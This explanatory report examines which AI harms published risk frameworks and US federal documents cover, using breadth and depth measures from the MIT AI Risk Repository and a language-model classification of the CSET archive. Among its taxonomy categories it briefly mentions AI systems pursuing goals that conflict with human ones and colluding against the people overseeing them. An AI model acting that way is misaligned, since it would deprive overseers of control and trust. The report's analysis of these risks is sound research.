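# Why some AI harms get attention in risk frameworks while others are neglected

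## Risk frameworks, coverage and neglect

An AI risk framework is a published document that sorts the possible harms of artificial intelligence into categories. Researchers, standards bodies, legislatures and AI companies write them. They range from a page of headings to long statutes, but each lists, explicitly or implicitly, the harms its writers thought worth naming. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) compared 74 frameworks and found that most mentioned failures of AI systems, while very few mentioned the welfare of AI systems or the problems that can arise when many AI systems interact.

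Coverage means whether a risk framework addresses a given harm, and how fully. It matters because companies use frameworks to decide what to test, and governments use them to decide whom to regulate. A harm may get little coverage because everybody has overlooked it, because it is minor, or because some other body already handles it well, and counting mentions is not enough to tell which.

### Four kinds of framework

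Academic taxonomies are the simplest kind. The best known is part of the AI Risk Repository, a public database kept at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), and its main use is to give people a common vocabulary. Slattery and colleagues point out that one writer may use "privacy" to mean that a model should not leak its training data, while another may mean that citizens should be free from government surveillance. They suggest that companies use the taxonomy as a checklist in design reviews and that auditors build their tests around it, though nobody has to do either. Following the Society for Risk Analysis, they define AI risk as "the possibility of an unfortunate occurrence" connected with developing or deploying AI. Anything that might go wrong, however small or improbable, meets that definition, so the taxonomy lists harms without ranking them.

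The leading US government standard for managing AI risk is the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), a voluntary framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the Commerce Department. It describes seven qualities of a trustworthy system, including safety, security, privacy and fairness, and groups an organization's work into four functions called govern, map, measure and manage. "Map" covers working out a system's context and possible impacts, and "manage" covers deciding what to do about them. NIST defines risk as a combination of an event's probability and the size of its consequences, but leaves each organization to decide how much risk it will tolerate.

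The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, is a binding law that sorts uses of AI into tiers, from minimal to unacceptable risk, and imposes heavier duties as the risk rises. Most uses fall in the lowest tier. *Risk levels*, a guide to the Act from the German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, lists spam filters, product suggestions and computer games as examples of uses that face few rules or none. High-risk systems carry duties on data quality, documentation and cybersecurity, and the Act bans some uses outright. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a set of amendments in force since July 27, 2026, postponed the high-risk duties and banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent.

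Company policies are narrower still. A frontier safety framework is a company's published policy on which dangers of its most capable models it tests for and what it does when they appear. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), written by the company behind ChatGPT, has three "tracked categories": biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity capabilities, and the ability of AI to speed up AI research. For each, OpenAI sets a "High" threshold, which calls for safeguards before release, and a "Critical" one, which calls for safeguards even during development. To enter the tracked list a capability must create a risk that meets five criteria:

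- someone can trace a plausible path from the capability to severe harm;
- tests can measure the capability;
- the harm would be severe, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage;
- nobody could have brought about the same outcome with the tools of 2021;
- the harm would strike at once, or nobody would have a feasible way to remedy it.

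Capabilities that don't qualify for OpenAI's main list may still become "research categories", which OpenAI studies without applying its full set of thresholds. Nuclear and radiological capabilities are in this group, though a nuclear attack would plainly be severe enough for the main list. So even in a document about the worst harms, OpenAI does not select by severity alone.

These policies have practical consequences. OpenAI reported in *Path to Astra*, published on September 1, 2026, that its Astra model had become the first to meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity and so needed stronger safeguards. Companies also revise these policies. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI had already begun rewriting its policy that August. Anthropic (2026) released the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary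 framework limited to catastrophic risks, in February. Company policy and law are also becoming harder to separate. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a document explaining how its practices match new requirements in California and the EU.

### The 24 subdomains

The four examples are hard to compare directly because each classifies something different. Slattery and colleagues classify harms and hazards, NIST classifies qualities of a system, the AI Act mostly classifies uses, and OpenAI classifies capabilities. To check whether all four cover fraud, for example, a reader first has to translate them into one list. The MIT taxonomy, which has seven domains divided into 24 subdomains, has become a common choice for this.

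| Domain | Subdomains, in plain terms |
|---|---|
| 1. Discrimination and toxicity | 1.1 unfair discrimination against groups and misrepresentation of them; 1.2 users' exposure to toxic content; 1.3 worse performance for some groups |
| 2. Privacy and security | 2.1 leaking or inferring sensitive information; 2.2 security flaws in AI systems and attacks on them |
| 3. Misinformation | 3.1 false or misleading information; 3.2 loss of a shared picture of reality |
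| 4. Malicious use | 4.1 mass disinformation and surveillance; 4.2 cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm; 4.3 fraud, scams and manipulation aimed at particular people |
| 5. Human–computer interaction | 5.1 overreliance on AI and unsafe use of it; 5.2 loss of human agency |
| 6. Social, economic and environmental harm | 6.1 concentration of power and benefits; 6.2 inequality and worse jobs; 6.3 devaluation of human work and creativity; 6.4 races between developers or states; 6.5 governance failure; 6.6 environmental harm |
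| 7. Failures and limits of AI systems | 7.1 AI pursuing goals that conflict with human ones; 7.2 dangerous capabilities; 7.3 unreliable performance; 7.4 lack of transparency; 7.5 AI welfare and rights; 7.6 interactions among many AI systems |

The category numbers follow the published paper. On the project's website, the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *The AI Risk Repository*, fraud is 4.2 and cyberattacks and weapons are 4.3, so anyone who compares counts by number alone could match the wrong categories.

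The subdomains also differ in kind. Fraud and environmental damage are harms, while races between developers (6.4), governance failure (6.5) and lack of transparency (7.4) are closer to conditions that make other harms more likely or harder to correct. Some subdomains overlap. An AI system that helps someone build a weapon could belong under 4.2, as misuse, or under 7.2, as a dangerous capability, and Slattery and colleagues accept that some risks span several domains. A low count for one subdomain may therefore mean only that the same risk was counted under another.

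### Breadth and depth

Coverage has two parts, breadth and depth, which a single count would not separate. Breadth is the share of documents in a collection that mention a harm. Depth is the share of the documents mentioning the harm that also describe specific measures against it.

Suppose 40 out of 100 documents mention a certain harm, and 10 of those 40 set out measures against it, such as a test that developers must run before release. The breadth is 40/100, or 40 percent, and the depth is 10/40, or 25 percent. Multiplying the two gives the share of all 100 documents that set out measures, which is 0.40 × 0.25 = 0.10, or 10 percent.

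A second harm might appear in only ten documents, eight of which include measures for it, giving it a breadth of 10 percent and a depth of 80 percent. The first harm gets four times as much attention when measured by breadth, but the second gets more than three times as much when measured by depth. The second harm's pattern might be expected for a specialist subject that few people raise but those few take seriously. The first harm's pattern looks more like that of a phrase writers copy from one list to the next.

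Both metrics are crude. They give a preprint the same weight as a statute. Depth is also unstable when few documents mention a harm. If only two do, a single document can change the figure by 50 points. And a document counts toward depth if it contains specific measures, whether or not those measures would work.

### Three conditions that people call neglect

People who complain that frameworks neglect a harm may have any of three situations in mind, and the remedy differs for each.

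A framework may omit a harm entirely. OpenAI's policy, for example, includes environmental damage in neither its tracked nor its research categories. A harm that many frameworks omit has low breadth.

A document may also name a harm without giving any detail. Slattery and colleagues found some entries, such as "damage to political and economic institutions", too broad to classify by cause. Readers of such an entry can't tell what the damage would consist of or how anyone could prevent it. A harm can therefore be covered widely but in little depth.

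The last situation, in which a document describes a harm and its remedy well but makes nobody responsible for acting, is harder to detect. A small example is a new provision in the amended AI Act that allows companies to process sensitive personal data, such as data on ethnicity, when they need it to find and correct bias in their systems. For systems outside the high-risk class, the provision states that it creates no obligation to look for bias. The gap may be harmless, since those companies may have other duties, for instance under discrimination law. But a researcher who coded the passage for specific measures would probably mark it as deep coverage, and neither breadth nor depth would show that the measure is optional.

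### Why uneven coverage need not be a mistake

Covering all 24 subdomains equally would make little sense. NIST notes that AI risks differ and that trying to eliminate risk entirely can waste scarce resources. A harm may get little space for at least four good reasons.

The simplest explanation for why a harm gets less attention is that it is less severe. Severity here means the expected damage from a harm, with each possible level of damage weighted by its probability. A harm with a 1 percent chance of killing 10,000 people and a 99 percent chance of killing nobody has an expected toll of 100 deaths, the same as a harm that is certain to kill 100. (In the AI Act, "severity" means only the size of the damage, and "risk" means the combination of severity and probability.) If coverage closely followed severity, uneven coverage would be a sign that the system was working.

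Some harms are also harder to reduce. No single company can end a race between states, so a company may have good reason to say little about such races in its policy. But a problem can also look intractable because few people have worked on it.

A harm may get little space in a framework because general law already covers it. The AI Act leaves the protection of personal data to the EU's existing data protection rules, and its 2026 amendments let some of the Act's duties lapse for products whose own safety laws protect people at least as well. Thin treatment of privacy in such a text would therefore be weak evidence of how well the law protects privacy. But existing law does not always make a new rule redundant. Child sexual abuse material was illegal in the EU long before 2026, and lawmakers still used the amendments to add a specific ban on AI systems that produce it.

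Finally, the harm may lie outside a document's purpose. OpenAI says its other safety work deals with many harms below the threshold of the *Preparedness Framework*, which it set high so that the most severe risks would get attention in proportion to their size. A slow decline in the quality of jobs could cost hundreds of billions of dollars and still fail OpenAI's fifth criterion, since it would build up gradually and governments would have time to respond. That is a fair reason to leave it out of this one policy, but if every organization can say that a harm belongs in somebody else's framework, it may end up in none.

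### What would show real neglect

A harm is neglected if frameworks cover it less than some stated standard warrants, so low coverage alone does not establish neglect. The standard has to come from outside the frameworks. Severity is the natural choice, and one way to estimate it is to ask experts to rate harms, although they may give high ratings to the harms they have read most about. Where no estimate exists, we cannot tell whether a harm is neglected, since NIST warns that being unable to measure a risk does not imply that the risk is either high or low.

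Low coverage of a severe harm is some evidence that the harm is neglected. The case is much stronger if the legitimate reasons for low coverage don't apply, meaning that workable measures exist but nobody has adopted them, no other law with an active enforcer deals with the harm, and even documents whose stated purpose includes the harm omit it. The most telling comparison would be between two harms that match on severity, tractability and legal status but differ greatly in coverage.

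Changes in coverage over time can also help, if the harm itself has not changed. In July 2025 the White House's AI Action Plan directed NIST to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change from its framework. NIST is now preparing a revised version. If it removes the references, coverage measured by counting mentions will fall, without any new evidence that misinformation has become less harmful.

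Four explanations might account for whatever neglect remains. The first, legal precedent, is that drafters favor harms for which existing law already supplies concepts, duties and wording. The second, measurability, is that harms enter frameworks when someone can test for them and report a result. The third, institutional incentives, is that organizations give more space to harms that suit their mandates and interests, and less to harms that would be damaging for them to acknowledge. The fourth, author communities, is that groups of researchers who mostly write with, cite and train one another each list the harms they already study.

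More than one of these explanations could be true at once. Legal precedent is hard to test because earlier law can either increase or reduce coverage. A drafter who finds a good privacy statute may copy its language into a new AI framework, or may leave privacy out because the statute already covers it.

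## Counts of the harms that published frameworks include

The AI Risk Repository gives breadth figures for all 24 subdomains. To produce them, Slattery and colleagues found the frameworks, copied out every risk each one lists, and assigned each risk to a category. Their choices at each step affect the percentages.

### Finding the frameworks

In April 2024 the team searched Scopus, a database of academic publications, and seven preprint servers. They looked for English-language records with a term for artificial intelligence, a word such as "framework" or "taxonomy", and "risk", "harm" or "hazard". The search and suggestions from experts produced 17,288 records.

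Two researchers screened 7,945 of these records and left 9,343 unread. They first labeled a small random sample as relevant or irrelevant and gave the labels to ASReview, a program that learns from them and moves likely matches to the front of the queue. One of their conditions for stopping was a run of 50 irrelevant records. This method saves a lot of work but can miss documents. The team had picked four papers in advance that any good search should find, but because of a bug, only three had come up by the time they stopped using the first model. A second model found the missing paper within its first two records.

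To qualify, a document had to propose its own classification of AI risks that applied across countries and industries. The team excluded book chapters, theses, commentaries, and anything about only one kind of risk or one AI tool. They read 91 documents in full, and 43 frameworks qualified: 21 from the search, 13 from following citations, and 9 from experts.

The other 31 frameworks came later from recommendations. The team asked people whose frameworks were already included to suggest others, put a public form on the project's website, and asked experts they met at events. Between May 2024 and March 2025 they received 44 suggestions, of which 22 qualified. The database search found only 21 of the 74 frameworks in the 2026 edition, so the rest of the collection depends on which frameworks people cited or recommended.

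### Sorting the risks

The 74 frameworks list 1,725 risks. Slattery and colleagues recorded each risk as it appeared in its framework and coded 1,506 of them by domain. Many risks fit more than one subdomain. AI-generated disinformation, for example, could count as misinformation or as malicious use. They placed each coded risk only in the subdomain that fit best.

The team started with a 2022 taxonomy of language-model risks by Weidinger and colleagues at DeepMind, which they chose because it was broad and often cited. One researcher tried to fit 100 risks into it, and the team added or renamed categories for those that did not fit. They did the same with another 100 risks and then with the remaining 577 in the first edition. The risks that most often did not fit concerned failures of AI systems, security flaws, races between developers, and weak governance, all of which now have their own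 subdomains.

A separate classification records whether each framework attributes a risk to a human or an AI system, whether the outcome is intentional, and when it occurs.

### Which harms appear most often

The median framework covers 8 of the 24 subdomains, and the range is 1 to 20. A framework counts as covering a subdomain if it lists at least one risk there, so these figures measure only breadth.

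The table gives the share of frameworks that mention each subdomain in the 2025 edition (65 frameworks) and the 2026 edition. The last column gives each subdomain's share of all individual risks.

| Subdomain | Frameworks, 2025 | Frameworks, 2026 | Risks, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 Unfair discrimination and misrepresentation | 63% | 63% | 6% |
| 4.2 Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 57% | 60% | 5% |
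| 2.1 Leaking or inferring sensitive information | 59% | 56% | 5% |
| 7.3 Unreliable performance | 56% | 56% | 8% |
| 4.1 Mass disinformation and surveillance | 51% | 51% | 6% |
| 7.1 AI pursuing goals that conflict with human ones | 48% | 49% | 7% |
| 6.2 Inequality and worse jobs | 41% | 44% | 4% |
| 6.1 Concentration of power and benefits | 41% | 41% | 4% |
| 6.6 Environmental harm | 38% | 38% | 4% |
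| 3.1 False or misleading information | 37% | 37% | 3% |
| 4.3 Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation | 40% | 37% | 5% |
| 2.2 Security flaws and attacks | 37% | 34% | 7% |
| 5.2 Loss of human agency | 33% | 34% | 3% |
| 1.2 Exposure to toxic content | 33% | 33% | 8% |
| 5.1 Overreliance and unsafe use | 32% | 33% | 4% |
| 6.3 Devaluation of human work and creativity | 35% | 32% | 2% |
| 7.4 Lack of transparency | 33% | 30% | 3% |
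| 6.5 Governance failure | 30% | 27% | 4% |
| 7.2 Dangerous capabilities | 25% | 26% | 5% |
| 6.4 Races between developers or states | 21% | 21% | 1% |
| 1.3 Worse performance for some groups | 17% | 16% | 1% |
| 3.2 Loss of a shared picture of reality | 16% | 16% | 1% |
| 7.6 Interactions among many AI systems | 5% | 7% | 3% |
| 7.5 AI welfare and rights | 3% | 3% | <1% |

Coverage is very uneven. Five subdomains appear in more than half of the frameworks, and fourteen more appear in 26 to 49 percent. AI welfare and multi-agent risks appear far less often than the rest. Only two documents (3 percent) include AI welfare, a 2016 literature review by Meek and colleagues and a 2025 taxonomy by Uuk and colleagues, so two new publications that included it could almost double the percentage. Five frameworks list multi-agent risks, all from 2024 or 2025.

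Harms can rank quite differently by their share of individual risks, shown in the last column. Toxic content accounts for as many individual risks as any other subdomain, although only a third of the frameworks mention it, probably because those that do split it into many categories, such as hate speech, violence and pornography. A fifth of the frameworks mention races between developers, but these make up only 1 percent of the risks, which suggests that writers tend to name the problem once and move on. Only a third as many frameworks mention multi-agent risks as mention races, but multi-agent risks make up a larger share of the total, partly because Hammond and colleagues wrote a whole report about them.

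The frameworks also place most risks (62 percent) after deployment. They place 13 percent before it, and the remaining 25 percent could occur at either stage or have no clear timing. Governance failure is the only subdomain they place mainly before deployment. The split depends on how Slattery and colleagues define deployment, which starts when end users, and not just developers, are using a product. An accident with a model that a company is still testing internally would therefore count as happening before deployment.

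The coders recorded when a framework presents a harm as occurring, which may be well after somebody could have stopped it. The 13 percent is therefore not the share of risks that developers could prevent before release. For example, frameworks place 61 percent of discrimination risks after deployment and 16 percent before, but many of these risks come from biased training data that exists long before anyone uses the system.

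### What changed between editions

The first edition, published in August 2024, covered 43 frameworks and had 23 subdomains. Discrimination appeared in 63 percent of the frameworks, privacy in 61 percent and AI welfare in 2 percent. By 2026 the collection had grown by 72 percent. Discrimination still appeared in 63 percent of the frameworks, while privacy had fallen to 56 percent and AI welfare had risen to 3 percent because one more framework mentioned it. Between the 2025 and 2026 editions, no subdomain's share changed by more than three percentage points.

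Much of this stability is built in. Each edition keeps the frameworks from the one before, so more than half of the 2026 collection is the same set of documents as in 2024. The supplementary tables show which subdomains each framework covers, which makes it possible to separate the original frameworks from the later ones. (Two of the original 43 contain no risks that the team could code, leaving 41.)

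| | Original 41 frameworks | 31 later additions |
|---|---|---|
| Mention privacy (2.1) | 25 (61%) | 16 (52%) |
| Mention cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm (4.2) | 22 (54%) | 21 (68%) |

Privacy appears most often in the original group, while weapons and cyberattacks appear most often in the additions. The pooled percentages mostly hide this reversal. Writers may have become more worried about security as AI systems became more capable, but the figures can't establish that because the way frameworks entered the collection changed at the same time, from a systematic search to recommendations. The additions are also not all recent. The first 13, described in the MIT AI Risk Repository's *Repository Updates* (2024), include a 2018 review of research on the safety of artificial general intelligence. Coding practice changed too, and a single author now extracts and codes the risks in each update.

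The list of subdomains changed only once. It still had 23 in December 2024, when the collection held 56 frameworks. The 2025 edition added a 24th subdomain, multi-agent risks, which include AI systems failing to coordinate, escalating a conflict, or colluding against the people overseeing them. The law firm Burges Salmon, in *MIT living AI Risk Repository*, attributes the addition to recent research on how AI agents interact. The same edition added three frameworks that describe such risks, including Hammond and colleagues' report. None of the original 43 frameworks has an entry under the new subdomain.

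Earlier writers may still have covered multi-agent risks. The taxonomy places each risk in only one subdomain, and it had none for risks involving several AI systems until 2025. But that subdomain has stayed small since then, and when the MIT AI Risk Repository applied the same taxonomy to an archive of mostly American government documents, multi-agent risks and AI welfare were again among the least covered.

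The MIT AI Risk Repository's *Repository Update* (2025) lists the nine newest frameworks in the collection, including one on robots and other AI systems with physical bodies, one on AI agents that carry out scientific research, and two built from records of real incidents. None of the nine led to a new subdomain. Either the 24 existing subdomains already covered the harms these frameworks describe, or coders fitted harms into those subdomains even when the match was poor.

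### Earlier counts of ethics guidelines

Researchers counted the principles in AI ethics guidelines before they counted risks. *The Global Landscape of AI Ethics Guidelines* (Jobin, Ienca and Vayena, 2019) examined 84 documents and grouped their contents under 11 ethical principles. Transparency appeared in 73 documents, justice and fairness in 68, non-maleficence (doing no harm) and responsibility in 60 each, and privacy in 47. The least common principles were sustainability with 14, dignity with 13 and solidarity with 6. *Worldwide AI Ethics* (Corrêa and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 200 guidelines. Transparency was again the most common principle, with reliability and safety second and justice and fairness third.

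These counts partly agree with the Repository. Fairness is near the top in all three. Privacy appears in 56 percent of the guidelines that Jobin, Ienca and Vayena reviewed and, by coincidence, in 56 percent of the frameworks in the 2026 edition.

Transparency ranks first in both counts of guidelines, but "lack of transparency" appears in only 30 percent of risk frameworks and ranks seventeenth out of 24. This gap probably reflects the kind of document more than how much experts on AI risk care about transparency. A guideline describes what a good AI system should be like, and transparency is an obvious thing to ask for. A risk framework lists what can go wrong, and a system that nobody can explain is often a reason why some other harm goes unnoticed. Environmental concerns are more common in the risk frameworks, where 38 percent include environmental harm, than in the 2019 count of guidelines,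 where 17 percent included sustainability. The two categories are not identical, so this is at best weak evidence that attention has grown.

### How the categories shape the percentages

How finely a framework's harms are divided into categories affects how well covered each category looks. In drafts of the first edition, one subdomain covered both AI systems whose goals conflict with human ones and the dangerous capabilities that such systems might have. The team later split it into conflicting goals (7.1), which appear in 49 percent of frameworks, and dangerous capabilities (7.2), which appear in 26 percent. A combined subdomain would appear in 37 of the 72 frameworks with codable risks, or 51 percent, which would hide the low coverage of dangerous capabilities. Autonomous weapons had their own subdomain in an early draft but now belong to a broad one that also contains cyberattacks and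 biological weapons. That subdomain is the second most common in the table, at 60 percent, but this figure doesn't show how many frameworks mention autonomous weapons.

Among the seven domains, those with more subdomains also have higher breadth. The two domains with six subdomains each are at 78 and 77 percent, the two with three are at 73 and 70 percent, and the three with two are at 67, 52 and 47 percent. A framework has more ways to count as covering a domain that contains more topics. The causation may also run the other way, since a subject that many frameworks discuss in detail provides more material to divide into subdomains. In either case, the 47 percent for misinformation is not enough to conclude that the subject is neglected.

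Some of the frameworks that the count treats as equals are closely related. The collection includes three taxonomies by Weidinger and colleagues, from 2021, 2022 and 2023. The first two cover the same 13 subdomains, and the third covers those 13 and two more. Each taxonomy counts separately, so the 13 shared subdomains are counted three times. The interim and final versions of the International AI Safety Report, written under Yoshua Bengio, also count separately and overlap in ten subdomains. Weidinger and colleagues' 2022 taxonomy fits the Repository's categories well because it was the starting point for them. Evidence about citations and collaboration would be needed to determine whether a few circles of authors wrote much of the collection.

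### What the collection leaves out

Slattery and colleagues wanted broad classifications, so they excluded documents about only one category of risk, such as a taxonomy of unfair decisions. They added this rule after registering their plan for the review, to keep only the most relevant documents. The rule makes sense for building a general taxonomy, but it makes the collection a poor guide to how much experts have written about any particular harm. A harm with a large specialist literature that seldom appears in general lists will look as rare as one that nobody studies. The team also did not apply the rule strictly, since they included Hammond and colleagues' report, whose risks all fall into a single subdomain.

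They also excluded documents about a single industry or country, which are likely to give the fullest treatment of harms that arise mostly in one setting, such as farms, hospitals or courts. They left out documents not in English because they lacked the resources to find and translate them. The collection includes the *AI Safety Governance Framework* from the Chinese government committee TC260, but it could not include a framework that exists only in Chinese, Arabic or Spanish. The direction of the resulting error is unknown.

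The team took every category in the Repository's taxonomy from risks that at least one framework lists, so a harm that every framework omits has no category and cannot appear in the table as having zero coverage. With 72 usable frameworks, the lowest figure a category can normally have is one in 72, or 1.4 percent. AI welfare, at 3 percent, has the lowest coverage in the table, but harms without a row may be covered less.

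### The case of animals

Harm to animals is one example of a neglected harm. *Moral Consideration of Nonhumans in the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (Owe and Baum, 2021) reviews how research papers, statements of principle and practical projects in AI ethics treat nonhumans. They found that attention to nonhumans was limited and inconsistent, and that most of it went to the moral status of AI systems. Animals got less, although far fewer people doubt that animals can suffer than doubt that AI systems can.

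The Repository's taxonomy has the same imbalance. It includes a subdomain for AI welfare but none for animal welfare. None of the short definitions of the 24 subdomains mentions animals, and the longer description of AI welfare refers to them only to compare their rights with those AI systems might one day have.

The team did come across harms to animals, and in December 2024 it added a framework by Coghlan and Parker that deals only with them. According to the MIT AI Risk Repository's summary, the framework covers intentional harms, which society either accepts or condemns; unintentional harms, which may be direct or indirect; and benefits that animals miss out on. A self-driving car that fails to recognize a deer would do unintentional, direct harm, while an AI system that helps a farm keep more hens in less space might do intentional harm that society accepts.

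In the 2026 edition, Coghlan and Parker's framework counts toward one subdomain, environmental harm. The Repository defines that subdomain by the energy data centers use and by the materials and carbon footprint of AI hardware. Some indirect harm to animals fits, because pollution and climate change affect them too, but the harms to the deer and the hens do not. A reader of the table would see one more framework that mentions environmental harm but could not tell that it is about animals.

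The number of frameworks on each subject does not explain the difference. One framework among the original 43, Meek and colleagues' review, was enough to give AI welfare a subdomain. Coghlan and Parker's framework was also the only one on its subject when it arrived, and it was far more detailed, but by then the taxonomy was largely settled and a coder could put it under an existing heading. The new heading for multi-agent risks, added in 2025, was based on three frameworks. Timing and the coders' judgment may have mattered as much as the amount of material.

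Other frameworks may mention animals in passing. Readers could look for those mentions in the Repository's database of individual risks, but the subdomain percentages can't reveal them. A company that works through all of the taxonomy's 24 subdomains in a design review, as Slattery and colleagues suggest, will also never be prompted to ask what its product does to animals.

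## Counts of the harms that United States government documents include

A taxonomy in the AI Risk Repository can list a harm without obliging anybody to act on it, but governments can require action. The MIT AI Risk Initiative, which runs the Repository, used its 24 subdomains to study government documents. It worked with the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research center at Georgetown University that keeps an archive of about 1,000 laws, bills and policies on AI. A language model assigned the scores, so the results depend partly on how well it applied the categories.

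### The archive

CSET opened the archive, called the AI Governance and Regulatory Archive (AGORA), in July 2024. Arnold, Schiff and colleagues explain in *Introducing the AI Governance and Regulatory Archive (AGORA)* that it includes documents that "directly and substantively" address AI and generally leaves out older laws that merely apply to it. For example, the Civil Rights Act of 1964 does not qualify, though it bears on racially discriminatory AI, but a federal regulation explaining how the Act applies to AI does qualify.

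The Emerging Technology Observatory, the CSET project that maintains the AGORA archive, aims to include every federal AI law and regulation enacted or proposed since 2020, according to its *Documentation*. The Observatory collects state and foreign documents only as the occasion arises, so the archive is mostly American.

Before the MIT project, trained human annotators were already using a detailed codebook to tag each document with themes from AGORA's own list of 77. Arnold and colleagues tested how consistent this tagging was by giving the same 21 documents to two pairs of annotators. On a measure where 1 means perfect agreement, the pairs scored 0.83 overall, but as low as 0.43 on individual themes.

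### Classifying documents with a language model

*Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (Mylius, Slattery and colleagues, October 2025) describes a pilot that compared five language models with six human reviewers on six documents. CSET reports that the team then chose Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and used it to classify more than 950 documents.

Six documents make a small test, especially for rare harms. In the later federal count, only 9 of 684 documents mentioned multi-agent risks. Six documents drawn at random from that set would have about an 8 percent chance of including any of the nine, so a test this small can hardly show whether a model can detect the subject.

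In April 2026, CSET announced in *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* that an update had extended the work to more than 1,000 documents. According to a post with the same title in the newsletter learnbydoingwithsteven, the team replaced a five-point scale with a three-point one, which it considered more reliable, and rewrote the instructions to make the model less overconfident.

The three scores are:

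- no coverage, if the document does not mention the risk;
- minimal coverage, for a mention of no more than a few sentences without specific measures;
- good coverage, if the document describes comprehensive measures with clear procedures, typically in a paragraph or more.

Documents with minimal or good coverage count toward breadth, but only those with good coverage count toward depth. The length guideline could sometimes produce misleading scores. A law that bans a practice in one sentence might score as minimal, while a page of procedures for a voluntary study could score as good.

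The MIT AI Risk Initiative says its systematic validation study of the classifier is ongoing, and it uses spot-checks to find mistakes in the meantime.

### The "governance failure" error

The most covered subdomain in the pilot was governance failure, which is regulation and oversight too weak or slow to manage AI risks. Taken at face value, this would mean governments write more about their own shortcomings than about privacy or security.

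The more likely explanation is that the model counted documents as covering governance failure because their purpose is governance. AGORA consists of governance documents, so terms like "oversight" and "risk management" appear throughout it. A bill that creates an oversight board covers governance failure only if it discusses how oversight might fail. An early results page, the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Governance Map*, marked the category with an asterisk and warned that the model's understanding of it was "not correct enough" to support the ranking.

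The rubric now counts a description of governance structures only if the document explicitly describes how those structures might fail. This rule may have solved only part of the problem. The MIT AI Risk Initiative still warns that the model tends to overestimate coverage when governance-related language is present. In the September 2026 count of federal documents, governance failure still ranked second, with 267 mentions, and 107 of those documents received a score of good coverage, more than for any other subdomain. It is unlikely that so many federal texts describe in detail how regulation might fail, so the figure is best left out of any ranking.

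This error pushed scores in the same direction each time, so it did not cancel out over a thousand documents, as random mistakes partly would, and a larger archive would only have repeated it. An overall comparison between the model and human reviewers could also fail to reveal it, because overall agreement can be high when 23 categories match well and the 24th has a serious error.

According to the newsletter's summary, the model also had trouble distinguishing neighboring stages of an AI system's life, such as deployment and monitoring, and it recognized economic sectors mainly when a document named them outright.

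### What 684 federal documents cover

The fullest published results are from Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability*. They took the classifications for 684 federal documents whose last major activity, such as proposal or enactment, fell between January 2020 and January 20, 2026. (Their main purpose was to compare the coverage of economic sectors with expert ratings of those sectors.)

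The model found that 332 of the 684 federal documents mention the risk of flaws in AI systems and attacks on them, so breadth is 48.5 percent. It scored 73 of those 332 as having good coverage, so depth is 22.0 percent. Those 73 documents make up 10.7 percent of all the federal documents.

The table gives the same figures for 14 subdomains. The last column repeats the share of expert frameworks in the 2026 edition of the AI Risk Repository that mention each one.

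| Subdomain | Mentions | Good coverage | Breadth | Depth | Expert frameworks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security flaws and attacks | 332 | 73 | 49% | 22% | 34% |
| Unreliable performance | 261 | 71 | 38% | 27% | 56% |
| Races between developers or states | 251 | 41 | 37% | 16% | 21% |
| Leaking or inferring sensitive information | 184 | 48 | 27% | 26% | 56% |
| Lack of transparency | 163 | 72 | 24% | 44% | 30% |
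| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 112 | 48 | 16% | 43% | 60% |
| Unfair discrimination and misrepresentation | 87 | 37 | 13% | 43% | 63% |
| Exposure to toxic content | 38 | 17 | 6% | 45% | 33% |
| AI pursuing goals that conflict with human ones | 38 | 10 | 6% | 26% | 49% |
| Environmental harm | 38 | 2 | 6% | 5% | 38% |
| Concentration of power and benefits | 21 | 1 | 3% | 5% | 41% |
| Devaluation of human work and creativity | 16 | 0 | 2% | 0% | 32% |
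| Interactions among many AI systems | 9 | 1 | 1% | 11% | 7% |
| AI welfare and rights | 0 | 0 | 0% | none | 3% |

The table lists subdomains by name because Hung and colleagues use the website's numbering. Their appendix also swaps the definitions of two subdomains, the one on fraud and the one on cyberattacks and weapons. This is probably a mistake made in preparing the appendix table, but if the team gave the model the swapped definitions, it may have counted some documents about fraud under cyberattacks and weapons, and vice versa.

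No subdomain has a depth above 50 percent. Most federal documents that mention a given harm give it a few sentences and no detailed measures. Hung and colleagues suggest that this brevity may partly reflect a wish to keep rules flexible. It may also be what they call symbolic governance, in which a document acknowledges a risk without setting enforceable terms. They add that length and specificity alone are not enough to tell which explanation is correct.

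The percentages in the last column are mostly higher, partly because frameworks are meant to be broad. The median framework covers 8 subdomains, while federal documents cover an average of just under 4. If both groups covered the subdomains in the same proportions, the federal percentages would be a little under half the framework percentages.

A larger share of federal documents than of frameworks include security flaws, and the same is true of races between developers or states. Conflicting goals appear in 49 percent of frameworks but only 6 percent of federal documents, and concentration of power falls from 41 percent to 3. Federal writers therefore seem to have different priorities from the people who write taxonomies, since greater specialization alone would not change the ranking of harms this much. Small differences between the two sets of percentages mean little, because humans coded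 one set of documents and a language model coded the other.

AI welfare and multi-agent risks rank at the bottom of both lists, while environmental harm and concentration of power rank low only in the federal documents.

### Where breadth and depth disagree

Toxic content ties for seventeenth in breadth but has the highest depth of any subdomain. Competitive dynamics, the Repository's name for races between developers or states, ranks fourth in breadth but nineteenth in depth among the 23 subdomains with at least one mention. Federal documents refer to such races more than six times as often as they refer to toxic content, but a document that raises toxic content is nearly three times as likely to set out detailed measures as one that raises competitive dynamics.

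Depth does not measure how many documents cover a harm in detail. The archive has 41 federal documents with good coverage of competitive dynamics and 17 with good coverage of toxic content. A reader looking for draft legislation on either would find more on competitive dynamics, but would need longer to separate it from the passing mentions.

Toxic content, conflicting goals and environmental harm are each mentioned in 38 documents. But 17 describe detailed measures against toxic content, compared with 10 for conflicting goals and only 2 for environmental harm.

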